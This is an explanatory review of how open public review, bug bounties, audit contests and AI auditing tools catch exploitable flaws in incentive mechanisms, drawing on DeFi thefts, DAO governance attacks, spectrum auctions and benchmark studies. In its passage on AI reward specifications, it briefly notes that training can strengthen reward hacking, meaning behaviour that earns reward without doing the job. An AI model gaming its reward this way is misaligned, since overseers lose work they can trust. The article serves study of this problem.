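# How well open public review catches exploitable flaws in incentive mechanisms

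## What is being reviewed, who reviews it, and how success can be measured

An incentive mechanism is a set of rules that ties payoffs to actions. Examples include auctions, lending services, voting systems and the reward functions that train AI systems. People who design such rules often publish them and invite outsiders to look for flaws, hoping that many readers will notice what a few designers missed. Most of the evidence on how often this works comes from systems where a flaw in the rules lets a stranger take money.

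One example is Euler, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain whose code anyone could read. According to Euler Labs' own account, *War & Peace* (2024), its developers bought more reviews than was usual in the industry and offered $1 million to anyone who reported a critical fault. In July 2022 an update went live with one check missing from one function. The firm that reviewed the update was also Euler's insurer and would have to pay up to $10 million if something went wrong. The fault stayed in public view for eight months "despite a $1M bug bounty being in place during that time", as the developers said in a statement quoted by CoinGeek. Nobody reported it, and in March 2023 a thief used it to take about $197 million, then returned the money over the following weeks.

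Euler's missing check was an exploitable flaw, meaning a feature of the rules or their code that lets someone gain in a way the designers did not intend, at others' expense or against the purpose of the rules. In open review, the rules or code are published and anyone who wishes to can examine them. A catch is a flaw that somebody reports and the owners repair before anyone profits from it. Euler had a catch too, when a friendly hacker used the reward offer to report a smaller flaw that every earlier auditor had missed. The July 2022 update repaired that flaw but created the one with the missing check.

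### Where the evidence comes from

Most of it comes from decentralized finance, or DeFi, which covers lending, trading and similar services run by programs on a blockchain. These programs, called smart contracts, hold and move money according to their code, and no person checks for odd requests. Many smart contracts depend on an oracle, a component that feeds them outside data, usually prices. If the oracle supplies a wrong price, the contract still acts on it. DeFi also has flash loans, which require no collateral but must be repaid within the same blockchain transaction. Because attackers can use these loans, reviewers can't dismiss an attack just because it would take a lot of money to carry out.

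DeFi code usually stays public for as long as the service runs, so anyone, including thieves, can read it at any time. Project owners also pay for reviews. In an audit, a firm reviews the code for a fixed fee. An audit contest is a time-limited public review in which anyone may report flaws and share in a prize pool, with more money for severe and rare findings. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay whoever reports a flaw, usually in a system already in use. Zellic's *Audit Competition FAQ* describes the contest as a hybrid that combines the deadline and fixed cost of an audit with the open participation of a bounty. Code4rena, the platform that started the practice and that Zellic later bought, typically accepts submissions for one to three weeks and draws more than 100 participants on average, according to its documentation page *Competitions*. The platform normally publishes the findings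 afterwards, which gives researchers a lot of contest data. The main source of new contest data is ending, because Code4rena announced in 2026 that it would shut down, as AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reported.

Every paid review has a scope, the part of the system that the owner asks reviewers to examine, and much of the system can lie outside it. In April 2026 attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains), although every smart contract involved ran as written. The bridge was set to accept messages approved by a single verifier, and the attackers had compromised machines that the verifier relied on. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* points out that code audits do not ordinarily examine such settings. OpenZeppelin sells audits and so has an interest in attributing the loss to something audits don't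 cover, but its description of what auditors normally examine seems fair.

Some blockchain projects are run as decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which token holders vote on rule changes that code then carries out. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, describes the usual sequence. Someone with enough tokens submits a proposal. After a short delay, the system records how many votes each holder has, and voting runs for a fixed period. The proposal passes if a majority approves and enough holders have voted. Some DAOs then impose a delay, called a timelock, before the proposal is executed. Each proposal includes a written description and a payload, the code that will run if it passes, and any holder may read both. Many DAOs first discuss proposals on a public forum, but this is often only a convention, and the final vote may be the only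 required step. A holder who reads the payload carefully gains only some protection for the value of their tokens.

Spectrum auctions, in which governments sell licences to use radio frequencies, are reviewed more slowly and officially. A 1997 United States statute, quoted by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), requires the agency to allow "an adequate period" for public comment on proposed auction procedures before it issues bidding rules. For example, the FCC's *Auction of Flexible-Use Licenses in the Upper C-Band* (2026), a notice of 24 July, sets out proposed rules for the sale of 3,248 licences. Interested parties had until 24 August to comment and until 8 September to reply to one another. Bidding should begin in April 2027, after a mock auction for qualified bidders. The FCC sought comment even on details such as whether to keep a $25 million cap on the discount that any one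 small business can claim, a limit meant partly to curb abuse. Commenters receive no fee. Companies that intend to bid have the most reason to read the proposals closely, but a company that spots a loophole may gain more by saving it for the auction.

AI reward specifications are the least open of the four settings. A reward specification is the set of rules, tests or grading models that decide which behaviour earns an AI system reward in training. For instance, a system learning to write software might earn reward whenever its program passes a set of tests. Companies seldom publish the specifications behind their leading models, so the readers are mostly their own staff. There is no customary comment period, and an outsider who suspected a flaw would usually have little to inspect and no prize to claim. Training itself amounts to a search for flaws, because it strengthens whatever scores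 well, including behaviour that earns the reward without doing the job (reward hacking). Because there is so little outside review to study directly, the longer records of markets and votes are worth consulting.

### Four groups of flaws and a missing denominator

The natural measure of a review is its catch rate, the share of all the flaws in a mechanism that ended as catches. To calculate it one would have to sort every flaw into one of four groups:

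1. reported and repaired;
2. reported and not acted on;
3. missed and exploited;
4. missed and never exploited.

Contest reports and published audits give an incomplete record of the flaws that reviewers reported and owners repaired. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, report that by the firm's own count it found more than 700 critical and high-severity flaws before the code went into use. The total is evidence that review finds serious flaws, though weaker evidence than it appears, because severity is a reviewer's judgement and nobody can tell how many of the flaws a thief would have found.

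Reports that nobody acted on come to light mostly when a theft prompts people to check old records. In October 2021 the security firm Trail of Bits reported a rounding problem in Balancer, a decentralized exchange, and marked it "undetermined severity" because it could not establish whether anyone could profit from it. When the firm reviewed a newer kind of trading pool in September 2022, the library containing the relevant arithmetic was out of scope. In November 2025 attackers used the same weakness to drain more than $100 million, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). This case is hard to score because a reviewer found the flaw four years early, but the process as a whole still failed. Index.vn's *ZetaChain dismissed bug report that could have prevented a $334,000 exploit* describes a smaller case. If this secondhand account is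 right, the attacker combined several design flaws, of a sort that can look harmless one at a time.

Thefts leave the best record because the blockchain ledger is public and victims complain, but the totals still differ. Rekt's *Wrong Attack Surface* observes that five security firms would give five different figures for the first half of 2026, because some count only verified exploits on the blockchain while others include frauds by a project's own founders.

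Flaws that everyone missed and nobody has exploited leave no record, though they may still be exploited later. Euler's missing check went unnoticed and unexploited for eight months. Truebit, a protocol for verifying computations, had run for years when an attacker found a way to buy its tokens for nothing. Cantina's *The Truebit Exploit Explained* notes that people often treat such longevity as a proxy for security, reasoning that somebody would have found any bug by now.

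The gap spoils the arithmetic. Write *R* for the flaws that owners repaired after a report, *I* for those they ignored, *E* for those that reviewers missed and thieves exploited, and *U* for those still unseen. Then

catch rate = *R* / (*R* + *I* + *E* + *U*).

In a hypothetical system, reviewers got 40 flaws repaired, owners ignored 2 reports, and thieves used 3 flaws that the reviewers had missed. Leaving out *U*, the number of unseen flaws, the catch rate is 40/45, or 89%. Five unseen flaws would lower it to 80%, and 55 would lower it to 40%, but the public record would look the same in all three cases. A catch rate based only on known flaws is therefore an upper bound on the true rate, which no source on DeFi, DAOs, auctions or AI rewards can give for a system in use.

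Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* used about three years of Code4rena reports to estimate how many people a contest needs in order to find all the bugs. It computed the smallest group of participants who had together made every finding in the report. This is a sensible way to compare participants with one another, but "all the bugs" here means only those that somebody in the contest reported, so the calculation leaves out any that everyone missed. The same article acknowledges that finding every bug is often impossible.

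The answer also depends on whose review is being scored. Auditors missed Euler's smaller flaw, which was later caught through the bounty. The weakness in KelpDAO's bridge counts as a failure if the question is whether anyone checked the bridge, but not if it is whether an auditor read the contracts correctly. Four audit firms reviewed Balancer's code, but Brener and colleagues explain that each had a different scope, so their reviews shouldn't be counted as four checks of the same lines. An experimenter who plants flaws, or uses code whose flaws are already recorded, can at least measure the share of those flaws that reviewers find.

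### Coding errors and design flaws

A single catch rate would combine coding errors, in which the program departs from its designer's intent, with design flaws, in which the program works as intended but the intended rules can be gamed.

Euler's missing check was a coding error. The designers meant to stop borrowers from pushing their own accounts into an unsafe state, but the code failed to do so on one obscure path. Neutron, a blockchain whose operators had put it into maintenance mode by the summer of 2026, had a design flaw instead. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that someone spent $20,200 on Neutron's voting tokens, enough to pass a proposal that handed over control of two applications holding $9.5 million between them. The attacker took about $1.8 million before the operators paused the network. The vote was valid, but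 the voting rule relied on the false assumption that a winning share of the tokens would always cost more than the assets it controlled.

Many cases are harder to classify. *Clockwork Finance* (2021), a paper on the economic security of smart contracts, describes a range from typing mistakes in code to ordinary arbitrage (profit from price differences between markets), and acknowledges that many exploits fit neither description well. One of its examples is bZx, a lending protocol. The developers of bZx could easily have added a check that some basic condition still held, so the root cause can be seen as a software failure. But the same reasoning applies to a great many design flaws once somebody has thought of the check that would have stopped them, so the label can depend on how much the person applying it knows at the time.

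Published counts of attacks do not always use this division either. *SoK* (2021), an earlier survey of DeFi as a whole, separates "technical" from "economic" exploits by how the attack runs. An economic exploit is one the attacker cannot complete in a single all-or-nothing transaction, so it has upfront costs and may fail. Under that definition, gaming a rule within one transaction counts as a technical exploit, even if the code did exactly what the designer intended. The survey also states that economic risks "cannot be solved by technical means alone". This claim about design seems right under either definition.

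Reviewing for design flaws is harder than reviewing for coding errors. Someone looking for coding errors can compare the program with a specification, a comment in the code, or normal programming practice. Someone looking for design flaws has no such reference. They have to imagine a player with other aims and enough money, and then persuade the owners that a rule they chose on purpose is a bad one. Paid review tends to focus on coding errors. Feichtinger and colleagues examined 28 real incidents at DAOs and found that most involved human or economic weaknesses, while audits concentrated heavily on code. Spectrum rules reach commenters as prose, so nearly all the flaws at issue there are design flaws. A reward specification can have both kinds at once, such as a bug in one test script and another test that runs perfectly but measures the wrong thing.

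## Theory: when more reviewers should find more flaws

The best-known argument for open review comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers wrote over the internet, worked so well. In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and named this Linus's Law after Linus Torvalds, who ran the project. He meant that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will soon pin down almost every problem, and somebody will find the fix obvious. Torvalds replied that these are often two different people, and that finding the problem is harder.

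Raymond's main evidence was that Linux had not collapsed from its undiscovered bugs. This is decent evidence about bugs that disrupt users' work, because a user whose machine crashes has a reason to complain. It is weaker evidence about exploitable flaws, which may cause no trouble until someone looks for them.

### Independent reviewers and shared blind spots

The simplest way to make Linus's Law precise is to suppose that *n* people review a mechanism, that each has the same chance *p* of noticing a particular flaw, and that one person's success or failure has no bearing on anyone else's. All of them miss the flaw with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one person finds it is

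1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A crowd of 100 reviewers, roughly the size of an average Code4rena contest, finds a flaw about 87% of the time if each reviewer has a 2% chance of noticing it. If each has a 0.1% chance, the crowd finds it about 10% of the time and would need some 2,000 members to get back to 87%. For any *p* above zero, the chance of finding the flaw approaches certainty as reviewers are added, so Raymond is right in the limit. But "enough eyeballs" can mean a hundred people for one flaw and several thousand for another, and nobody running a review knows *p* for the flaws still hidden.

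The formula also requires the reviewers to be independent, and they rarely are. Reviewers who learned from the same courses and the same past hacks tend to check the same things. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a flaw depends on something none of them knows about, such as how traders behave in a panic. Then their chance of finding it can't exceed 70%, no matter how many similar reviewers join.

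Adding reviewers can help less than expected even when they work entirely apart. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved that if some faults are harder to find than others, applying the same method twice finds fewer faults than independence would imply. This happens because a first miss is evidence that the fault is hard to find, which makes a second miss more likely.

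For example, suppose a review misses easy flaws 10% of the time and hard flaws 90% of the time, and both kinds are equally common. One review then misses half of all flaws on average. Two reviews both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 81% of the hard ones, which is 41% overall, more than the 25% given by squaring the average miss rate. In general, the share that both reviews miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate across flaws.

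The effect is just as large for the crowd of 100. If each reviewer has a 3.9% chance of seeing each flaw in one half of the set and a 0.1% chance of seeing each flaw in the other half, the average is still 2%, but the crowd finds about 54% of the flaws instead of the 87% given by the simple formula.

Littlewood and colleagues also showed that combining different methods can catch more flaws than if the reviews missed flaws independently of each other. If the second review is good at exactly what the first is bad at, the two reviews in the example miss only 9% of the flaws. Two reviews are unlikely to complement each other this perfectly, but even partial differences help. The idea comes from earlier work on safety-critical software, where engineers have several teams write the same program in the hope that the versions won't fail together. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion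 software* builds on the finding that separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, and shows that using different development methods reduces these shared failures.

Raymond similarly argued that more users find more bugs because each one stresses the program in a different way and brings slightly different tools. If so, the number of distinct approaches matters more than the number of reviewers. Fifty programmers and one auction theorist may well find more design flaws than a hundred programmers.

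### Estimating what is left

When reviewers' findings overlap, the size of the overlap can help estimate how many flaws they all missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to count animals, a method called capture-recapture. *The Undiscovered* (Geer 2015), a column on measuring security, gives the example of someone who catches, bands and releases 41 frogs at a pond, then returns a week later and catches 62, six of them banded. Since about a tenth of the second catch has bands, the original 41 are probably about a tenth of the pond's frogs, which puts the total at around 424.

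For two reviewers, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of flaws that each reports and *m* the number that appear on both lists. The estimated total is

*N* = *ab* / *m*.

If one reviewer reports 12 flaws, the other reports 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they found 16, so about four should remain. This seems to be a way to estimate the unseen flaws that any catch rate leaves out.

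The formula works only if all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a mechanism has 25 easy flaws and 25 hard ones, and each reviewer has a 40% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 4% chance of finding each hard one. Two reviewers will typically report ten easy flaws and one hard one each, with about four easy flaws in common and almost certainly no hard ones. The formula then gives an estimate of 11 × 11 / 4, or about 30 flaws in total. The reviewers have found 18 different flaws, so they would conclude that 12 remain, when the true number is 32. The estimate is too low because nearly all the overlap comes from the easy flaws, which makes the two lists look more complete than they are.

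Tests on real documents show the same bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several estimators on groups of different sizes, using NASA professionals' inspections of requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and none was accurate enough to rely on with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimation and improved the results with a correction based on past experience, but the designers of a new kind of mechanism may have no comparable experience to use.

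It can also be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this as one reason capture-recapture fails for automated testing, where two crashes may or may not have the same cause. Two written objections to an auction rule can be just as hard to match.

Instead of counting flaws, *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates how likely the next user is to encounter a defect that testing missed. The estimate is the number of defects found exactly once in testing, divided by the total number of times testers encountered any defect. With 10 such defects in 200 encounters, the estimate is 5%. It is too high on average, but not reliably so in small samples. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 encounters, it reached or exceeded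 the true value only 53% of the time.

This measure concerns ordinary users, which is the larger difficulty with applying it to incentive mechanisms. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one defect on the sign-in screen. A thief, however, would be willing to go through the obscure menu to exploit a defect.

### Who bothers to look

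So far *p* has been fixed, which assumes that everyone with access to the rules makes the same effort to read them. In practice people choose where to spend their time. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested Raymond's claim on 35 public bug bounties on HackerOne. They found that a researcher's expected payoff from continuing to search the same bounty soon diminished, because the frequency of reaching a *k*th bug fell roughly as 1/*k*^1.85 while the researcher's cumulative reward grew only as *k*^1.40. Researchers did better by spreading their efforts across bounties, and new bounties drew them away from old ones. After a bounty's launch, the rate of discovery fell roughly as 1/*t*^0.4, which would put it at about 40% of its first-week level by the tenth week.

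The results for bounties as a whole were more favourable to Raymond. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a bounty with twice as many researchers would yield about 2.1 times as many bugs. Maillart and colleagues take this as support for the view that each newcomer brings a fresh combination of skills. But the result is odd, because reviewers drawing on a fixed stock of flaws would increasingly duplicate one another, and total finds would grow more slowly than the number of reviewers. A likely explanation is that the figure comes from comparing different bounties, and companies with bigger and buggier products attract more researchers. Like the contest data, these figures leave out any bugs that everyone missed.

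Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, built a model in which people decide whether searching is worth their while. An organizer invites *n* people to look for a single flaw and offers a prize *V*. Each person has a private cost of searching. Anyone who searches finds the flaw with probability *q*, and if several people find it, one of them wins the prize at random. In equilibrium there is a cut-off, and only people whose costs fall below it search. Someone exactly at the cut-off just breaks even:

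cost = *V* × (chance that anyone finds the flaw) / (expected number of searchers).

If *s* is the probability that an invitee's cost falls below the cut-off, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ. This is the independent-reviewer formula with *qs* in place of *p*, but *s* shrinks as *n* grows because each extra rival makes the prize harder to win.

Sometimes this discouragement outweighs the benefit of inviting more people. In one of the paper's examples, where most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, the chance of success falls from 31.1% with two invitees to 29.2% with four before it starts to recover. The fall is small, and Gersbach and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, it disappears when the flaw is hard enough to find. It is therefore a poor reason to keep a review small.

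The ceiling on the chance of success is more important. In another example, the prize is 1, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and search costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25. The chance of success is 48% with 10 invitees, 74% with 100, and 79% with 1,000. Even an unlimited crowd would reach only about 80%, because about three people would search on average. The chance approaches 100% as the crowd grows only if the crowd includes people for whom searching has no net cost, perhaps because they enjoy it or want the reputation.

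Doubling the prize in the same example raises the ceiling to about 98%, which a bigger crowd cannot do. But if the flaw is so obscure that each searcher has only a 10% chance of finding it, the original prize is worth at most 0.1 to anyone who searches. That is less than the lowest search cost in the crowd, so nobody looks. The model is too pessimistic here because it assumes a search for one flaw of known difficulty. Real reviewers look for any flaw they can find, and may come across an obscure one while looking for common ones.

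Google's experience supports the emphasis on prizes. In July 2024 the company raised its top bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's internal records to compare the months before and after. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and reports about the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. Reports of high- or critical-severity bugs responded less, rising by 55% while the average payment for them more than tripled. The evidence that the higher rewards caused these increases is only suggestive, though Google's bounties with unchanged rewards showed no similar rise.

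The number of newcomers barely changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of researchers: professionals, who respond to pay, and incidental researchers, who come across bugs while using Google's products and hardly respond to pay. This fits the crowd-search model reasonably well, since finding bugs already takes incidental researchers little effort. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes planting bugs in the system for searchers to find as another way to make bounties more effective.

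### Reporting, exploiting and keeping quiet

The crowd-search model leaves out the possibility that someone finds a flaw and uses it. Let *B* be the reward for reporting, *X* the amount an exploiter could take, *k* the chance of keeping it, and *L* the expected cost of punishment, disgrace and a bad conscience. Someone who weighs only these things will report the flaw if

*B* > *kX* − *L*.

Euler offered a $1 million bounty and lost about $197 million to theft, so a person with nothing to lose would have preferred stealing if the chance of keeping the money was above roughly 0.5%. Maillart and colleagues worry about a milder version of this temptation, in which researchers sell their findings on the black market, and recommend making bounty payments simpler and more predictable.

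Most researchers have a lot to lose, however, and many would never consider theft. The payoff gap probably matters more for how hard each side looks than for whether researchers turn to theft. If a search has a one in 100 chance of success, it is worth up to $10,000 to somebody hoping for a $1 million bounty and nearly $2 million to somebody hoping to take $197 million. It can therefore make sense for a thief to spend months on an obscure possibility that an honest reviewer would sensibly drop. For minor flaws, however, a bounty may exceed anything a thief could make.

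Many readers of governance proposals and consultation papers have no prospect of a prize. In the crowd-search model, this means *V* is zero, and the only people who search are those who lose nothing on balance by searching. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a proposal contains a hidden flaw that would cost a DAO $10 million. A careful reading that was sure to expose the flaw would be worth $100,000 to the token holders together, but only $100 to someone who owns 0.1% of the tokens. That person will probably leave the reading to others, who have the same reason not to do it.

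The Linux volunteers partly escaped this free-riding problem. They used the software themselves, and in Raymond's account Torvalds kept them interested by letting them see their work improve it, sometimes daily. A token holder who reads another routine payload and finds nothing wrong gets little of that satisfaction.

People who comment on rules they will later play under have another reason not to report flaws. If a company points out a loophole in draft auction rules, the regulator closes it and the company's rivals benefit too. The company does better to save the loophole for the auction if it expects to gain more from it than it would lose if a rival used it first. This is an inference from the incentives, and there appears to be no published study of how often bidders do this. The nearest thing is an aside by Geer that the most skilled finders of software vulnerabilities "are not talking".

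Companies also have good reasons to report flaws. A loophole that every bidder can use may be worth little to any one of them, and a company that deals with the same regulator for decades may value the regulator's goodwill. We would therefore expect companies to report flaws that could hurt them and keep quiet about those they are especially well placed to use. A consultation could then attract hundreds of pages of expert comment that omit the flaws the experts most wanted to keep.

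### Predictions

If reviewers are close to independent and flaws are about equally hard to see, the flaws that thieves exploit should look much like the ones that reviewers catch, and adding reviewers should steadily reduce the number of exploited flaws. If shared blind spots matter more, design flaws and flaws that depend on how several systems interact should be more common among the exploited flaws than among the caught ones. Additional reviewers with the same background should then mostly repeat earlier reports, while a reviewer who uses a different method should find more new flaws.

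Higher rewards should bring in more serious reports, and thefts should occur mostly in systems where a thief could take many times the bounty. Because researchers' attention drifts to newer targets, a change made long after launch should be riskier than its size suggests.

When reviewers are unpaid, people with a large stake or a strong personal interest should catch most of the flaws, and voters should be especially likely to miss a harmful proposal that looks routine. Comments on auction rules should mostly be about provisions that put the commenter at a disadvantage. Some of the loopholes that later appear in the bidding should be ones that commenters had the skill to spot beforehand.

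AI search tools could shift the main failure from finding flaws to fixing them. In the crowd-search model, success approaches certainty as the crowd grows if the lowest cost of searching is zero, and AI tools are lowering that cost for both reviewers and thieves. Owners may then struggle to keep up with the reports. Wang and colleagues note that poor-quality AI-written reports were already adding heavily to bounty staff's workload in 2025. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that flaws used to go unfixed because nobody had found them, whereas organizations now often know about a flaw, rate its severity and release the product anyway. If this is right, a growing share of losses should come from flaws that were reported but never fixed.

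## Controlled tests: how many known flaws reviewers and tools find

In tests on programs whose flaws the experimenters already knew, individual human reviewers and older automated tools did badly. AI models have improved quickly during 2026, but different models tend to miss the same flaws.

### Developers reviewing code for $50

Andreina, Giesen and colleagues (2024), in *Defying the Odds*, tested people who write programs for Solana, a blockchain that competes with Ethereum. The researchers built a small marketplace where users could buy tokens, trade items and redeem coupons, and split it across three files of 60 to 140 lines each. One file did not check that an account's owner had approved a trade. In another, two multiplications could produce a number too large to store, leaving a much smaller one in its place. The third called an outside program without confirming that it was the right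 one. The researchers also added harmless faults, such as bad variable names, to make the task look like ordinary work.

Of the 55 people who finished, 20 sent spam or other unusable answers, which left 35 developers. On average, they had about four years of software experience and a little over one year of reviewing Solana programs. Each earned $50, and the median time for all three files was about 52 minutes.

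Seven of the 35 developers found at least one security flaw, and none found all four. Four noticed the missing approval, four noticed at least one of the multiplication errors, and two noticed the unchecked call. Twenty-nine would have released at least one of the flawed files. Most of the 35 had overrated themselves, since 25 had said they were fairly or completely confident that they could explain and fix missing approvals.

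On average, a developer noticed a flaw in a given file about 10% of the time. The group did much better, because somebody found a flaw in every file, so the 35 reviews together exposed at least three of the four flaws. Ten developers drawn at random from the 35 would have had a 76% chance of including someone who saw the missing approval, and a 50% chance for the unchecked call. This is roughly what we would expect from Raymond's argument when flaws are familiar, and these were very familiar. The three types make up 93% of all known vulnerabilities in Solana programs, according to an earlier count that Andreina and colleagues cite.

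An owner who received the 35 reviews would still have had to pick out the useful comments. Twenty-four developers made at least one comment that was wrong, unintelligible or empty, and some reported security flaws that didn't exist.

More experienced reviewers did no better. The correlation between flaws found and years spent reviewing Solana programs was −0.05, and the correlation with the number of programs reviewed was −0.02. With only 35 people, 28 of whom found nothing, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from experience. Some reviewers may still have been much more skilled than others. One developer found a flaw in all three files, which would happen in only about one in 40 such studies if the finds were distributed among reviewers at random.

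The 20% success rate probably understates what these developers could do in an audit contest. The researchers asked for an ordinary code review without mentioning security, and one participant said he hadn't checked for security mistakes because nobody had asked for a security audit. Only five of the 35 mentioned any of the harmless faults, which suggests that many weren't reading very closely. A contest gives people an explicit task, a week or more to do it and a much larger prize. On the other hand, the files were tiny compared with those in real projects, and participants didn't have to consider how prices or rival traders might behave. The study is better evidence about ordinary review of routine changes than about what a paid crowd would find.

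Andreina and colleagues scanned all 6,324 programs then running on the Solana blockchain and found the unchecked-call flaw in only 14, far fewer than they had expected given such weak reviewing. They attribute the low number to Anchor, a programming framework that automates checks of ownership and approval and is used by more than 88% of Solana programs. This kind of prevention works well for errors that look the same in every program, but it does much less for design flaws, because a framework's developers can't know what each project's rules are supposed to achieve.

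### Automated tools before AI models

Before AI models could review code, owners relied on programs that scan for known patterns of error. In *Smart Contract and DeFi Security*, Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues ran five of these tools on contracts involved in 127 real attacks that caused $2.3 billion in losses. The tools could have prevented 11 of the attacks, just under 9%, and $149 million of the losses.

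All 11 attacks that the tools caught involved reentrancy, in which a contract hands control to outside code before it has finished updating its own records. The tools missed the other two reentrancy attacks in the set and every attack of another type. In 95 of the 127 cases, none of the five tools checked for the type of flaw involved. Those cases included the two most common types, missing logic or sanity checks (42 attacks) and manipulated price oracles (29).

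Chaliasos and colleagues estimated that another class of tools might have prevented 47 attacks. With these tools, a developer first states a condition that should always be true of the program, and the tool then looks for ways to make it false. The estimate seems generous, because it assumes that the developer would have thought of the right condition before the attack, and identifying that condition is much of a reviewer's work.

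The tools also raised many other warnings, which the researchers did not check individually. They assumed that most were false or harmless, partly because real flaws in contracts holding millions of dollars would have attracted thieves. That seems reasonable, but an owner running the tools before launch would not have had this evidence and would have needed to read every warning.

### AI reviewers on old contest findings

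These results are now mostly of historical interest, because AI models can read a whole project and look for flaws that don't match a known pattern. The usual test of this ability is EVMbench, which OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released in February 2026. It contains 120 flaws that people reported in 40 Code4rena audits. In the detection task, an AI agent reads the code and writes a report, and a second model checks which of the known flaws the report identifies.

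Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) report in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that the best agent in the original test found 45.6% of the flaws. They repeated the test with 26 combinations of models, settings and supporting software, and the best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found 47.5%. They also tested the judging model on altered reports and found it accurate enough that grading errors should not affect the scores much.

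Newer models soon did better. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 detected 65.8% of the flaws unaided. With access to 83 sets of auditing instructions collected from public sources, it detected 80.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the same instructions but never opened them, and its score barely changed, from 51.7% to 53.3%.

Some of this success may come from memorization, because about 36 of the 40 projects predate August 2025 and their published findings may have been in the models' training data. Peng and colleagues have no direct evidence that the models memorized them. The list of flaws is also imperfect. OpenZeppelin (2026) points out that public records of security issues often include disputed and invalid reports, and argues that such problems can change how tools rank. *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis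 for Secure Smart Contract Development* (2026) warns that many collections of vulnerable contracts use function or variable names that can alert a model to the flaw. This is probably a bigger problem for contracts written as examples than for real projects like those in EVMbench.

Gao and colleagues also added up the prize money that human finders had originally won for each flaw. GPT-5.5, working unaided, found 65.8% of the flaws, but those flaws had earned only 49.7% of the money. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.8, which found 51.7% of the flaws, worth 26.4% of the money. Contests pay more for rare findings, so the models seem to have done worst on flaws that few people had noticed. This evidence is only suggestive, because payouts also depend on the size of each contest's prize pool. But if the models do tend to miss the rarer flaws, adding one to a human crowd will help less than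 its score implies.

EVMbench's detection score does not penalize false alarms, so an agent can raise it by reporting more suspicions. With the instructions, GPT-5.5 made 293 reports across the 40 projects, of which 33% matched a listed flaw. Some of the others may have been real flaws missing from the list. Even if none were, an owner would have had only about seven reports per project to check, which is little work for finding four-fifths of the known flaws.

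False alarms were a more serious problem with older models. In *On the Shoulders of Giants*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three other models 386 samples drawn from Code4rena findings and asked whether each was vulnerable. GPT-4o flagged 87% of the vulnerable samples and classified 81% of all samples correctly. But the published scores imply that about 90% of the samples were vulnerable, so answering "yes" every time would have been more accurate. The models chose the correct severity level in only 36% to 38% of cases and often rated minor problems as serious. An owner who gets many such warnings may reasonably start to ignore them.

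### AI reviewers on real attacks

A contest finding may describe a flaw that no thief would have used. To test AI agents on flaws that thieves did use, Peng and colleagues collected 22 attacks from after mid-February 2026, too late to appear in the training data of any model they tested. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded cases, or 65%. The same model scored lower on the contest findings, so memory can't fully explain its success. The comparison is rough because each attack case had only one flaw to find, and the researchers chose contracts they knew had one.

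Of the 22 flaws, all or nearly all of the eight agents found six, only one agent found each of another five, and no agent found the hardest four. The agents scored about 50% on average. If they had been independent and the flaws equally difficult, all eight would have missed a given flaw only about 0.3% of the time, so we would expect every flaw to be found by at least one agent. Four of the eight agents used the same OpenAI model at different settings, so it isn't surprising that they missed some of the same flaws.

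The easy flaws were usually in a single function, while the hard ones tended to involve several contracts or assumptions about how one protocol would behave when connected to another. This fits the prediction that shared blind spots matter most for flaws that depend on how systems interact, although 22 cases is a small sample.

A larger test gave lower scores. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 attacks from 2020 to 2026 and tested whether agents could find the flaw in each contract as it stood on the blockchain. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, scored 37.5% overall, 43.2% on cases rated easy and 27.9% on hard ones. The same model found 65.8% of the flaws in EVMbench without help.

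Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. An agent had to name the function that needed fixing and assign the flaw to one of five types. GPT-5.5 got the function right in 51% of cases and the type in 56%. A report that explained the danger but named a neighbouring function would have lost marks, even if it was enough to alert the owner. A single detection rate for AI reviewers therefore means little unless the reader knows what counted as a detection. The task was also harder in a way that matters in practice, because about a fifth of the contracts had no published source code and the agents had to work from a reconstruction.

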